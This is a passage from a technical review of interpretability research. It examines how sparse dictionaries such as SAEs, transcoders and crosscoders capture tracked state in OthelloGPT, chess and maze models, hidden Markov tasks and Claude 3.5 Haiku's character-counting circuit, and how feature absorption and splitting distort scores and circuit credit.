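Some of this shortfall came from choices in training. When Huben and colleagues tried earlier layers and stopped forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights, the count rose from nine to 33. Their OthelloGPT also had a 5% error rate on legal moves, compared with 0.01% for the original. But the higher error rate probably wasn't the main problem, since another group reported very similar results at layer 6 of the original model.

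Two further explanations came up in the discussion below the report. The first is that single squares may matter less in OthelloGPT's late layers, where the model mostly needs to represent which moves are legal. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) also finds that OthelloGPT's representations change with depth, from fixed attributes such as the edges of the board to changes in the tiles. The second is that sparsity can favour latents for combinations of squares over latents for single squares, as with the coloured shapes earlier. The commenter who suggested this also predicted that *combinations* of latents would classify the board well.

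### Rebuilding the board from all the latents

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a project that preceded SAEBench, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs for OthelloGPT and as many for a similar model that had learned chess from 16 million human games. The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 latents and read the residual stream after the sixth layer. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the same work, mentions the count of 33 and explains that the project started from a different assumption about what latents should mean.

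Karvonen and colleagues used two scores. One of them, *coverage*, is the F1 of the single latent that best classifies a property, such as "there is a white knight on f3", averaged over all properties.

*Board reconstruction* uses every latent that qualifies, in three steps:

1. On 1,000 games, find all the properties that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 95%, and label the latent with them. One latent can have several labels.
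2. On 1,000 other games, mark a property as present if any latent with that label fires.
3. Compare the resulting board with the real one, and average the F1 over positions.

A latent counts as firing if it exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum activation, usually between 0 and 20%. The best results were as follows:

| Game and score | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
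|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, best single latent | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, all latents | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, best single latent | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, all latents | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The low scores for untrained models show that the dictionaries pick up something the models learned. Karvonen and colleagues also left out chess pieces that were still on their starting squares, because the length of the transcript is enough to predict most of them. An SAE on the first layer of the chess model scored 0.52 for the whole board with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

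They attribute the gap between the two scores to the kind of latents the SAEs learned. Many latents fire for a configuration of pieces, such as "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3". When such a latent fires, both pieces are almost always there, but it doesn't fire in most positions that contain only one of them.

### Why a good board score can hide both effects

Suppose one of my discs is on square d3 in 400 out of 1,000 positions, and a dictionary has ten latents that each fire on a different 40 of those 400. Each latent responds to a different configuration that includes the disc. Every latent has perfect precision but only 10% recall, so the best F1 for a single latent is 0.18. All ten get the label "my disc on d3", and together they recover the disc's presence perfectly, so the board score is 1 despite this extreme splitting.

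Absorption disappears in the same way. In the toy hierarchy from earlier, the main latent misses the 20% of cases in which the child is present, and its F1 is 0.89. The child's latent fires only when the parent is present too, so it predicts the parent with 100% precision and gets the parent's label. The reconstruction then fills in exactly the cases the main latent missed. Any latent for a strict child feature meets the 95% rule, so the rule tends to select absorbing latents.

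Board reconstruction also uses latents that absorbed nothing. When a latent for "pawn on e4, knight on f3" fires, there is a pawn on e4, whether or not the latent's decoder column contains any of the model's direction for that pawn. The score depends only on when latents fire, so a perfect score does not show that the variable's direction is intact in the reconstructed activation, let alone that the rest of the model could use it.

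The 95% rule can also make a dictionary look worse than it is, because a latent with a precision of 94% contributes nothing. False positives can also add up when latents are combined. If ten latents all fire on the same 95 true cases and each also fires on a different five false cases, each has a precision of 95%, but together they mark 50 false cases and their combined precision is 66%.

The difference between 0.52 and 0.95 in Othello is also an imperfect measure of how much work is shared among latents. Cao and colleagues, who reused the evaluation code, point out that it divides the total coverage score by all 192 properties, even though it masks the 64 for empty squares. The highest possible score is therefore 128/192, or 0.667. If the published 0.52 comes from the same calculation, the average over the remaining 128 properties is 0.78.

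The untrained model's score is consistent with this correction. Over a whole game, the player to move holds about a quarter of the squares on average, so a latent that fired at every token would have a precision of 25%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.40. The correction raises the untrained model's score from 0.27 to 0.41, about the score expected from a latent that carries no information.

The best single latent for an Othello square is better than the raw figure suggests. Still, an F1 of 0.78 is what a latent would score if it had no false positives but missed more than a third of the true cases. Part of the remaining gap comes from the averaging, because coverage weights every property equally, while reconstruction counts squares as they occur, so common ones dominate it.

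The chess results show how much the answer depends on the property:

| Property | Linear probe | Best single latent | All latents | All latents, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Player to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| A given square is under threat | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
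| Player to move could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

One latent tracks "in check" perfectly, but chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so the text already contains this information. The queen result is very weak evidence because the untrained model does almost as well. Queens tend to be captured as a game goes on, so the number of moves is a good predictor of whether they are still on the board.

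Castling rights are the most useful row for someone who wants to track a state, because they persist for many moves and then end permanently. The probe shows that the model represents them, and the latents together recover them, but the best single latent falls clearly short. Absorption or splitting would produce these results, but so would a latent that is a poor detector, with others making up for it. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test for absorption or splitting.

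The probe also does badly on pins. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't represent pins linearly, and say more experiments are needed to find out whether it represents them at all. The poor result on pins therefore shouldn't be attributed to the dictionaries. The joint score for "could give check" is low for a different reason. Few latents reach 95% precision, so combining them scores lower than using one mediocre latent.

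Even the figures for the board itself are less certain than they appear, because the same paper reports 0.48 and 0.85 for chess pieces but 0.41 and 0.67 in its comparison of properties. The joint score is much higher in both pairs.

### Eight kinds of dictionary on the same board

Cao and colleagues compared eight types of dictionary for OthelloGPT, including standard, Gated, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Each had 8,192 latents. With default settings, their L0 ranged from about 33 to 1,808, which would have mixed up the effects of design and sparsity. They therefore chose the version of each type with an L0 closest to 219, which gave values between 184 and 260.

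Board reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. A linear probe reads the squares from the same layer with 99.4% accuracy, so the score of 0.464 must be due to the dictionary or the 95% rule rather than the model's encoding. The comparison can't show which design feature matters, because Karvonen and colleagues had released five of the dictionaries, while the other three were new and trained on rescaled activations. Cao and colleagues were trying to detect illegal moves and did not look for absorption or splitting.

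A shortage of active latents is an unlikely explanation. The board has 64 squares, so a code with about 200 active latents has room for one per square. Sparsity penalties can still favour absorption when there is room, as the proof of absorption shows, but this dictionary is not limited to too few active latents, unlike the toy BatchTopK dictionary.

Joint recovery was enough to detect illegal moves. Cao and colleagues measured the distance between activations at consecutive moves and found that it tends to be smaller around an illegal move. This distance separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of 0.68 on the model's own activations and about 0.75 on the Gated SAE's codes. On the codes, the distance sums changes across all 8,192 latents, so an analyst can use it to detect that something unusual happened without knowing which latent represents which square. Following a particular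 square, such as d3, still requires finding its latents.

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) asked how many latents simple rules can describe. The model played on a smaller board of 36 squares and ranked legal moves correctly 99.6% of the time. Zhang trained transcoders and SAEs with 8,192 latents at each of its six layers. For each latent, Zhang fitted a decision tree, which predicts whether the latent fires by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the moves so far. The share of latents that a tree predicted with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 35.8% in the first layer to 6.8% in the last for the SAEs, and from 58.1% to 1.8% for the transcoders.

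With the dictionaries in place, the model's accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%. Zhang concludes that the unexplained latents must reflect the model's representations rather than insufficient training. That conclusion is too strong, because good reconstruction rules out neither absorption nor splitting. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the reconstruction is perfect however much the child's latent has absorbed. A more modest explanation is that the list of questions was too short. Zhang estimates that none of the descriptions provided suits 13–20% of the latents.

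A decision tree can also make absorption look like success. Suppose the latent for "my disc on c3" is inactive whenever I also have a disc on c4. The tree needs only two splits to describe this, one for each square. The latent then counts as almost perfectly explained, although it no longer tracks c3.

### When a square changes hands

None of these scores measures whether a latent changes at the right moment. Karvonen and colleagues took activations only from the token just before white's move, because both models represent pieces relative to the player whose turn it is. If a black disc stays on d3 for ten moves, "mine" is true when black is to move and false when white is, so a perfect latent for "mine" switches at every move. An analyst who expected a latent for "black" might mistake this switching for a fault in the dictionary.

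One latent in the chess dictionaries was similarly puzzling because it fired for a knight on e2 or e7, two squares that seem unrelated. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it represents an opposing knight one row in front of its own back row, which is e2 when black is to move and e7 when white is.

Cao and colleagues tested the timing of updates with a probe instead of latents. They collected 1,000 Othello moves that flip exactly one disc and paired each with another legal move from the same position that doesn't flip that disc. When they ran the model on both versions, the probe's readings at the disc's square differed by 14 logits on average, so OthelloGPT updates its representation of a flipped disc at the move that flips it. Running the same pairs through a dictionary would show which latents change and whether any single one changes every time. This would directly test the prediction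 that absorption is common at updates.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a single latent in GPT-2 small that follows a changing state, namely whether a token is inside square brackets. Counting the brackets gives the correct answer. The latent comes from an SAE on the output of an early attention layer. It fires on tokens inside square brackets, and more strongly inside nested ones. Latents for opening brackets raise its activation, and latents for closing brackets lower it.

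Ge and colleagues analyzed a short text with one pair of brackets nested inside another. At a token after the inner pair had closed, the opening-bracket latent contributed 314% of the final activation, and negative contributions, mostly from the closing bracket, cancelled the excess. Most of the positive contribution came through one attention head, so the update could be traced to that head.

This case study gives no precision or recall, so we don't know how often the latent fails. Round brackets have a separate latent, so an analyst interested in brackets of any kind would need both. The trace also fades within a long bracket because the head attends less to the opening bracket the further back it is. This fading occurs in the model itself, and the dictionary captures it correctly.

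### Mazes: one latent or two

A maze has a simpler state than a board game. Two neighbouring cells are either connected or not, and this doesn't change. A maze can therefore test whether a dictionary captures a variable, but not whether the dictionary follows changes in that variable.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studies two six-layer transformers trained to find paths through mazes. The input lists the connections in random order, each as a pair of cells followed by a semicolon, and then gives the start and the goal. One model, Terry, solved 94.3% of mazes, and the other, Stan, solved 96.6%. The models differ mainly in how they represent a token's position. Stan adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which build position into the attention calculation.

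In both models, attention heads in the first layer copy information about the two cells to the semicolon after them. Spies and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream just after that layer. They then fitted decision trees that used the latents at a semicolon to predict which connection the semicolon belonged to.

For Terry, a single latent identified each connection almost perfectly. For Stan, each tree needed two latents, one specific to its connection and a generic one that appeared in every tree. Spies and colleagues call this a *compositional code*. An analyst who took just the connection-specific latent would have only part of Stan's representation.

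Spies and colleagues suspect the reason lies in the model, and that Stan doesn't fully separate a connection's position in the list from the cells it joins. A second SAE trained on Stan had the same code, so the code isn't an accident of one training run. But they studied only one model of each kind, and Stan also had eight attention heads per layer while Terry had four, so the role of position remains a guess, as they say.

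Full absorption doesn't fit their account of Stan. A connection's latent fires only at semicolons, so under full absorption the generic semicolon latent would never fire alongside it, and the two would not work together.

Partial absorption is harder to exclude. Spies and colleagues compared Stan's latents with the vectors that the attention heads write. The two agreed well only after the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the generic latent's direction from that of each specific latent. The specific latents therefore seem to contain some of the generic direction, as partly absorbing latents would. But the directions that the model writes might already overlap. Spies and colleagues didn't test for absorption, and the subtraction alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

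To check that the models use these latents, the researchers changed them and observed the model's path. They first replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, which by itself did not change the model's behaviour. Then, at every semicolon, they either raised a connection's latent to its highest observed value or set it to zero. They counted how often the model behaved as if the connection had appeared or vanished, using 200 examples per connection.

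Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on evidence that a connection exists than on evidence that it doesn't. Removal might also work less well because another latent carries part of the connection, as in absorption, or because later layers use the names of the two cells again, which the intervention left unchanged. Applying a probe for the connection to the reconstruction after turning the latent off would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe still detects the connection, other latents or the reconstruction's fixed offset are carrying it.

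For Stan, adding a connection through its specific latent worked in 35% of cases, and removing one never worked. The removal result is not evidence about Stan's latents, because the test required a maze that listed one more connection than any in Stan's training data, and Stan fails on lists that long regardless of any change to its latents. The 35% is more informative, because Stan sometimes handled an extra connection added through the dictionary when it could not handle the same connection in the text.

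### Hidden Markov models

In games and mazes, the model can work out the true state from its input. But it can usually only estimate the state of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states, with fixed probabilities for each move, and emits a visible symbol at every step.

X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on symbols from processes with four hidden states, then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the model's activations. This is a stricter version of the earlier calculation of how long a box stays occupied, because a flickering record of the state would distort the estimated probabilities.

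X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and counted how often the model went from one cluster to another. The measure of error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match. In the easy version of the task, the symbols reveal a lot about the state, and in the hard version very little. X then repeated the analysis with an SAE:

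| Version | Model's activations | With the SAE | Untrained model | Cluster labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.416 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

The SAE didn't improve recovery in any version, and only the medium version is informative. In the easy version, the untrained transformer does about as well as the trained one, so we learn little from it about what training produced. In the hard version, recovery from the model's own activations is no better than chance, so the SAE has nothing to preserve. In the medium version, training lowers the error by 0.050 and using the SAE raises it by 0.037, which removes about three quarters of the benefit of training.

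That loss is weak evidence about dictionaries in general, because undertraining could easily explain all of it. The SAE had 128 latents, with up to 16 active, and X trained it for two passes over about 19,000 activations (480 sequences of 40 tokens). Karvonen and colleagues used 300 million tokens for each of theirs. X didn't try other widths, longer training or other levels of sparsity, and describes the SAE as a fixed comparison.

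The model's encoding is another possible explanation. Even an ideal observer would name the current state correctly only 52% of the time in the medium version, so the best a model can do is track four probabilities that shift a little with each symbol. A dictionary might cover that continuous range with many latents, as it might for points on a circle, and the boundaries between them need not match the four states. X didn't examine individual latents, so we can't tell from the experiment whether this happened or whether any latent absorbed another.

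## What does a counter inside a language model look like through a dictionary?

The last section covered small models, each trained for a single purpose. Large language models also track some variables that a program can check exactly, such as the number of characters so far in a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, uses this number to determine when to start a new line.

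### The task and its variables

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and the line breaks before any word that would go past it. Suppose the width is 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which uses 42 characters and leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with the space before it and the period after it, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

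To get this right, the model needs the length of the next word and three other quantities:

- characters so far, counted from the last line break and including the current token
- line width, which the model has to infer from earlier lines
- characters remaining, which is the line width minus the characters so far

The input contains none of these. The model receives each token as an integer that doesn't indicate how many characters the token contains.

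To get test data, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. The program that wraps the text gives the true value of all three variables at every token. Because the width varies between documents, researchers can distinguish a latent that tracks the number of characters so far from one that tracks the number remaining.

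### Ten latents along a curve

The dictionary was a crosscoder with 10 million latents. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten whose activation rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. Each is active over a limited range, and the ranges overlap, so two latents are active at most counts. On the word "called" in the example, the two active latents covered roughly 35–55 and 45–65 characters. The true count was 42, slightly below the second range, so these limits are approximate. The ranges widen as the count grows.

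Overlap makes this counter easier to read than one whose latents divide the range cleanly. If a short word raises the count from 42 to 47, the same two latents can stay active while one weakens and the other strengthens. But the analyst needs both strengths to work out the count.

To see what the latents were approximating, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which traced a twisting curve through the six-dimensional space. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' decoder directions.

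Storing 150 counts along a curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart, or the vector for the largest count would have to be far longer than the vector for the smallest. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

This compromise makes the decoder directions of neighbouring latents similar, those of more distant latents partly opposite, and those of still more distant latents slightly similar again. An activation can therefore have a positive projection onto a latent's direction even when the count is far outside that latent's range. In a measure that adds up every positive overlap, such as SAEBench's absorption score, this could look like one latent taking over from another.

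The curve also doesn't prove that the count is a single multidimensional feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an alternative explanation for similar circles that represent the months of the year, which is that a model compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a small space.

### Does the model use the curve?

Gurnee and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first erased the six-dimensional subspace at one early layer. This greatly increased the model's prediction error where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. For comparison, they also erased a random subspace of the same size.

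They then changed the count that the model represented at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

a_patched = a_original − μ_original + μ_c

At three neighbouring early layers and the last two tokens, changing only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. This is strong evidence that the model uses the count, although the second experiment covered just one prompt.

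*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar result. Erasing a character-count subspace at layer 5 increased the error in placing line breaks, especially for wide lines, while erasing a random subspace made no difference.

The interventions in both papers acted on the whole subspace, so the results don't show what any one of the ten latents contributes, or that the dictionary divides the curve the way the model does.

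Open models contain similar latents. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study with public models and dictionaries. A linear probe for the count reached an R² (the share of variance it explains) of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues' linear probe on Haiku reached 0.985. In the public dictionaries, the 20 latents that varied most with the count peaked at positions spread across almost the whole line. One Llama latent fired most strongly around character 62.

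However, T-Tech wrapped every document at 150 characters. With a fixed width, a latent that fires 62 characters into a line is indistinguishable from one that fires when 88 characters remain. T-Tech's data also can't show whether latents split by line width, as they did in Haiku.

### Stable ranges, but some splitting

Michaud and colleagues worried that larger dictionaries might keep dividing a curve more finely. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found latents covering very similar ranges of the count in all three, with the ranges gradually widening at higher counts. They call this division of the count "canonical" and suggest that the start of the line, where the count has to begin near zero, anchors it.

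This is good evidence against endless splitting for this variable, though it comes from a single model.

SAEs represent other variables less neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and examined how they represent continuous variables such as years, temperatures and colours. They added latents one at a time to see how many it took to rebuild each variable's curve. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, because many partly redundant latents each contributed to it. The researchers call this *dilution*.

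Most of the dictionaries had some latents that tracked the last digit of a year and others that carried information about the decade. A last-digit latent might fire for 1984, 1994 and 2004, so an analyst would also need a decade latent to know the year.

Haiku's count also shows some splitting. Gurnee and colleagues describe three latents that fire at roughly 20–45 characters. One fires on lines of every width, another fires more in documents with long lines, and a third fires more near the end of the line.

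Suppose the count is 35 in two documents, one with 40-character lines and the other with 140-character lines. The latent for lines of every width fires in both. The end-of-line latent fires mainly in the narrow document, where only five characters remain, and the long-line latent fires mainly in the wide document. An analyst who had chosen either of these more selective latents as the main one could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped tracking the count in one of the documents.

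Full absorption doesn't explain this, because it would stop the general latent from firing wherever a more selective one fires. The selective latents look more like the "blue square" latents in Leask and colleagues' example, which combine two properties. Here those properties are the count and either the line width or the distance to the line's end.

The dictionary may have created these combinations, or the model itself may represent the count somewhat differently in wide and narrow documents. Researchers could check this as they would for stories and inventory lists, by training a probe for the count on narrow documents and applying it to the first 40 characters of lines in wide ones.

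### Tokens with no visible length

The count rises by the length of each new token, so tracing an update means finding where that length comes from. At layer 0, Gurnee and colleagues found latents that respond to short, medium and long tokens. Some common tokens activate none of these latents. In an appendix, they say they suspect that latents specific to those tokens have partly absorbed the length.

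This is only a suspicion, since the paper reports no absorption rate and no test of whether the token-specific latents supply the missing length. But it is plausible because a token's length is fixed, like its first letter, so "the token is 'the'" is a special case of "the token is short". Common tokens are also the most likely to have latents of their own.

If the suspicion is right, the analyst would miss part of the input to the update. Suppose a line has 20 characters and continues with "the engineers on". With their leading spaces, these tokens add 4, 10 and 3 characters. The long-token latent fires on "engineers" and the short-token latent on "on", but no latent labelled as a length fires on "the". The analyst can link the last two increases to a length latent, but not the first, from 20 to 24. A latent labelled "the word 'the'" may carry the length of "the", but its label gives the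 analyst no reason to connect it with counting.

The model would be unaffected, because it gets token length from its own activations and not from the dictionary. Token length is already present in the embeddings. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of tokens with the same number of characters, the averages formed a roughly circular pattern.

Researchers could adapt Chanin and colleagues' absorption test by probing for token length instead of first letters. They could then remove only the length component that a token's own latent supplies and check whether the count changes at later tokens. If the count didn't change, the latents for short, medium and long tokens might just be poor detectors of length.

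### Many heads write the count

No single component adds each token's length to a running total, even with every length visible. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads affect the count about four times as much as MLP layers, so they focused on the heads in the first two layers.

A simplified example shows how an attention head can count the characters in a line. The head starts with all its attention on the last line break and moves a fixed share to each token that follows. The line break contributes nothing to the head's output, while each later token contributes a vector proportional to the number of characters in that token. The output grows with the number of characters in the line so far, until the head has no attention left on the line break.

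The real heads in layer 0 use a rougher method and specialize in different parts of the line. One of them, L0H1, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens and writes a signal for "5–20 characters". Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its default signal is "about 40 characters", the length of eight five-character tokens. It lowers this signal if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads do much the same with different starting points.

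On this account, the heads mostly estimate the number of tokens and use token length as a correction. If absorption hides the length of "the", the analyst loses part of that correction but can still find most of the reason the count went up. Hiding the length of a token much longer or shorter than average would leave more of the change in the count unexplained.

The heads in layer 0 compute a new estimate of the count at every token. They work from the embeddings, before any count exists, so they can't add to the previous token's count. Layer 1 heads can then use the earlier estimates to refine the count. The "update" from 42 to 47 is therefore the difference between two estimates, and an analyst won't find a head that adds five.

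Gurnee and colleagues measured how accurately the heads together estimate the count by adding up their outputs and choosing the count whose probe responded most strongly. Five heads in layer 0 reached an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.93 would mean a typical error of about 11 characters, and 0.97 an error of about 7.5. When eight characters remain on the line and the next word needs ten, either error could easily put the break in the wrong place, so the later refinements matter.

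There is also a geometric reason for using several heads. A head can only take weighted averages of its inputs and apply a linear transformation, so it can't create much curvature that its inputs lack. The output of each important head in layer 0 lies nearly along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. These results describe the heads as a group, so they don't show how much of the count would remain if one head were missing.

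The model also uses several heads for the next step, estimating how many characters remain in the line. These *boundary heads* compare the count at the current token with the line width, which the model stores at earlier line breaks. In the residual stream, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. A boundary head's weights rotate these directions so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

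The boundary head that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so one head would not be enough to tell these counts apart. Two more heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of the three heads' outputs separates values that look similar in the output of one head.

Some unusual text can interfere with this counting. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark where counting should restart. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more, which supports the proposed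 role of these heads.

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B when they asked it to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length. The output of one peaks fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end, so their combined output grows as the target approaches. When the same heads process repeated strings of equal length, they compare two aligned curves, one for the current position and one for the target, as in Haiku.

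### The complexity tax

A list of latents and their interactions can describe this counter correctly but with needless complexity, which Gurnee and colleagues call a *complexity tax*. If ten latents represent the count and another ten represent the line width, describing one boundary head takes up to 100 pairwise interactions, and describing all three heads takes up to 300. Geometrically, each head just rotates one curve to line up with another at a certain offset.

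The geometric description also makes the splitting by line width less of a problem. An analyst can estimate the count without choosing a main latent, by projecting the activation into the six-dimensional subspace and finding the nearest point on the curve. Absorption can't suppress this estimate, because it is computed from the model's activation rather than the dictionary's code.

This approach requires the analyst to know the variable in advance. To draw the curve, Gurnee and colleagues had to label every token with its count and average the activations at each value. That is easy for characters in a line, but there is no such scale for how far two friends in a story have fallen out. Even for known variables, they warn that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time.

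The researchers first used probes and interventions without the dictionary, and made little progress. Some probes targeted quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width, and the researchers hadn't expected the model to store the line width only at line breaks. The latents led them to the right variables, though not immediately. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on text with known widths. T-Tech had a similar problem with automatic descriptions, which often sounded plausible but missed the latents' role in counting.

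Bhalla and colleagues tried to find such groups of latents without naming the variable first. They recorded only whether each latent was on or off, then fitted a model of which pairs fire together more or less often than their individual firing rates and their links to other latents would explain. Latents that cover different parts of one curve should fire together less often than expected, so the method can group them even if their decoder directions are not similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

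Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern. Haiku's split latents could cause a related problem. The latent that responds most strongly near the end of the line would probably fire with both the latents for the count and those for the characters remaining, so the method might merge the two variables into one group.

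## How do absorption and splitting misdirect credit for an update?

To find the heads that count characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers could label every token with its true count and compare each head's output with that count. Analysts without such labels usually work backwards through the latents. They start from a latent that seems to represent the variable, look for the earlier parts of the model that made it fire, and repeat the search for each of those. Absorption changes which latents fire, so this search can credit an update to a component that had no part in it instead of the one that made it.

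### Three ways to assign credit

Marks and colleagues start from ablation. They replace a latent's activation on one text with its activation on another and see how much some output m changes. In one of their examples, the texts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and m is how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. If they have only one text, they replace the activation with zero. To avoid a separate run for every latent, they estimate the effect from a gradient:

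effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to the latent) × (new activation − original activation)

This assumes that m responds linearly. *Integrated gradients*, which combine the gradients at ten points between the two activations, are slower but gave much better estimates in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues also treat the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the *error term*, as its own node, so that the circuit accounts for the whole activation.

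SAE latents in different layers usually have an MLP layer between them, and its response varies with the text. Dunefsky and colleagues put a transcoder in its place, which turns the credit that one latent gets for another into a simple product:

credit = (activation of the earlier latent) × (its decoder column · the later latent's encoder row)

Only the first factor depends on the text. If an attention head carries the signal from another token, the formula also includes how strongly the head attends to that token and how it transforms that token's representation. Dunefsky and colleagues trace a circuit by applying these formulas backwards from a chosen latent, keeping only the largest contributors at each step.

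*Attribution graphs* extend this approach to the whole model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace all the MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graph's nodes are the active latents, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the likely next tokens. Each edge is the direct contribution of one node to another. A latent's incoming edges add up exactly to the input to its activation function.

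To get this exact sum, they hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original run. The edges therefore leave out any effect a latent has on where the heads attend, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also points out. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended there. The same problem arises with a question about one of seven boxes, where the graph can show which object a head retrieved but not how the head selected the right box.

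In all of these methods, a component's direct credit for an active latent is the dot product of the component's output with the latent's encoder row. An inactive latent passes no credit back because the ReLU is flat below zero, so a small change in the latent's input doesn't change its output. Attribution graphs also include only active latents by default.

### Following the credit when a state is absorbed

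None of these papers works out how absorption affects credit, but their rules are easy to apply to the weights from the absorption proof. The results below come from that calculation, not from an experiment.

Suppose component A writes f1 ("the box is occupied") and component B writes f2 ("the box holds an apple"). Nothing else writes to the residual stream, so the activation is f1 + f2. A should get all the credit for the "occupied" state, and B should get none. In the proof, the main latent has encoder row f1 − d f2 and decoder column f1. The apple latent has encoder row f2 and decoder column f2 + d f1. Here d ranges from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption).

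For any d below 1, both latents fire and both contribute to the f1 part of the reconstruction. Their contributions lead back to A and B as follows:

| Path | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Through the main latent | 1 | −d |
| Through the apple latent | 0 | d |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

The total is correct no matter how much of the state the apple latent has absorbed. But to an analyst who looks only at the main latent, B appears to count against the state. At d = 0.5, A adds 1 to the main latent's input and B subtracts 0.5, which wrongly suggests that putting an apple in the box half emptied it.

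At d = 1, the main latent's input is 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't fire and drops out of the graph, along with its row of the table. The only remaining path is through the apple latent, which gives A a credit of 0 and B a credit of 1. The graph now attributes the whole "occupied" signal to B, which wrote nothing about occupancy.

The total is still correct at d = 0.99, so partial absorption seems harmless as long as the analyst adds up every path and keeps the signs. However, the scores that decide which nodes to keep often ignore signs. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and then follow the influence back from the output. Suppose a later node reads the f1 direction. The main latent supplies a share 1 − d of its input, and A accounts for 1/(1 + d) of the main latent's own input once the signs are gone. The scores are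 therefore

influence of A = (1 − d)/(1 + d)

influence of B = 2d/(1 + d)

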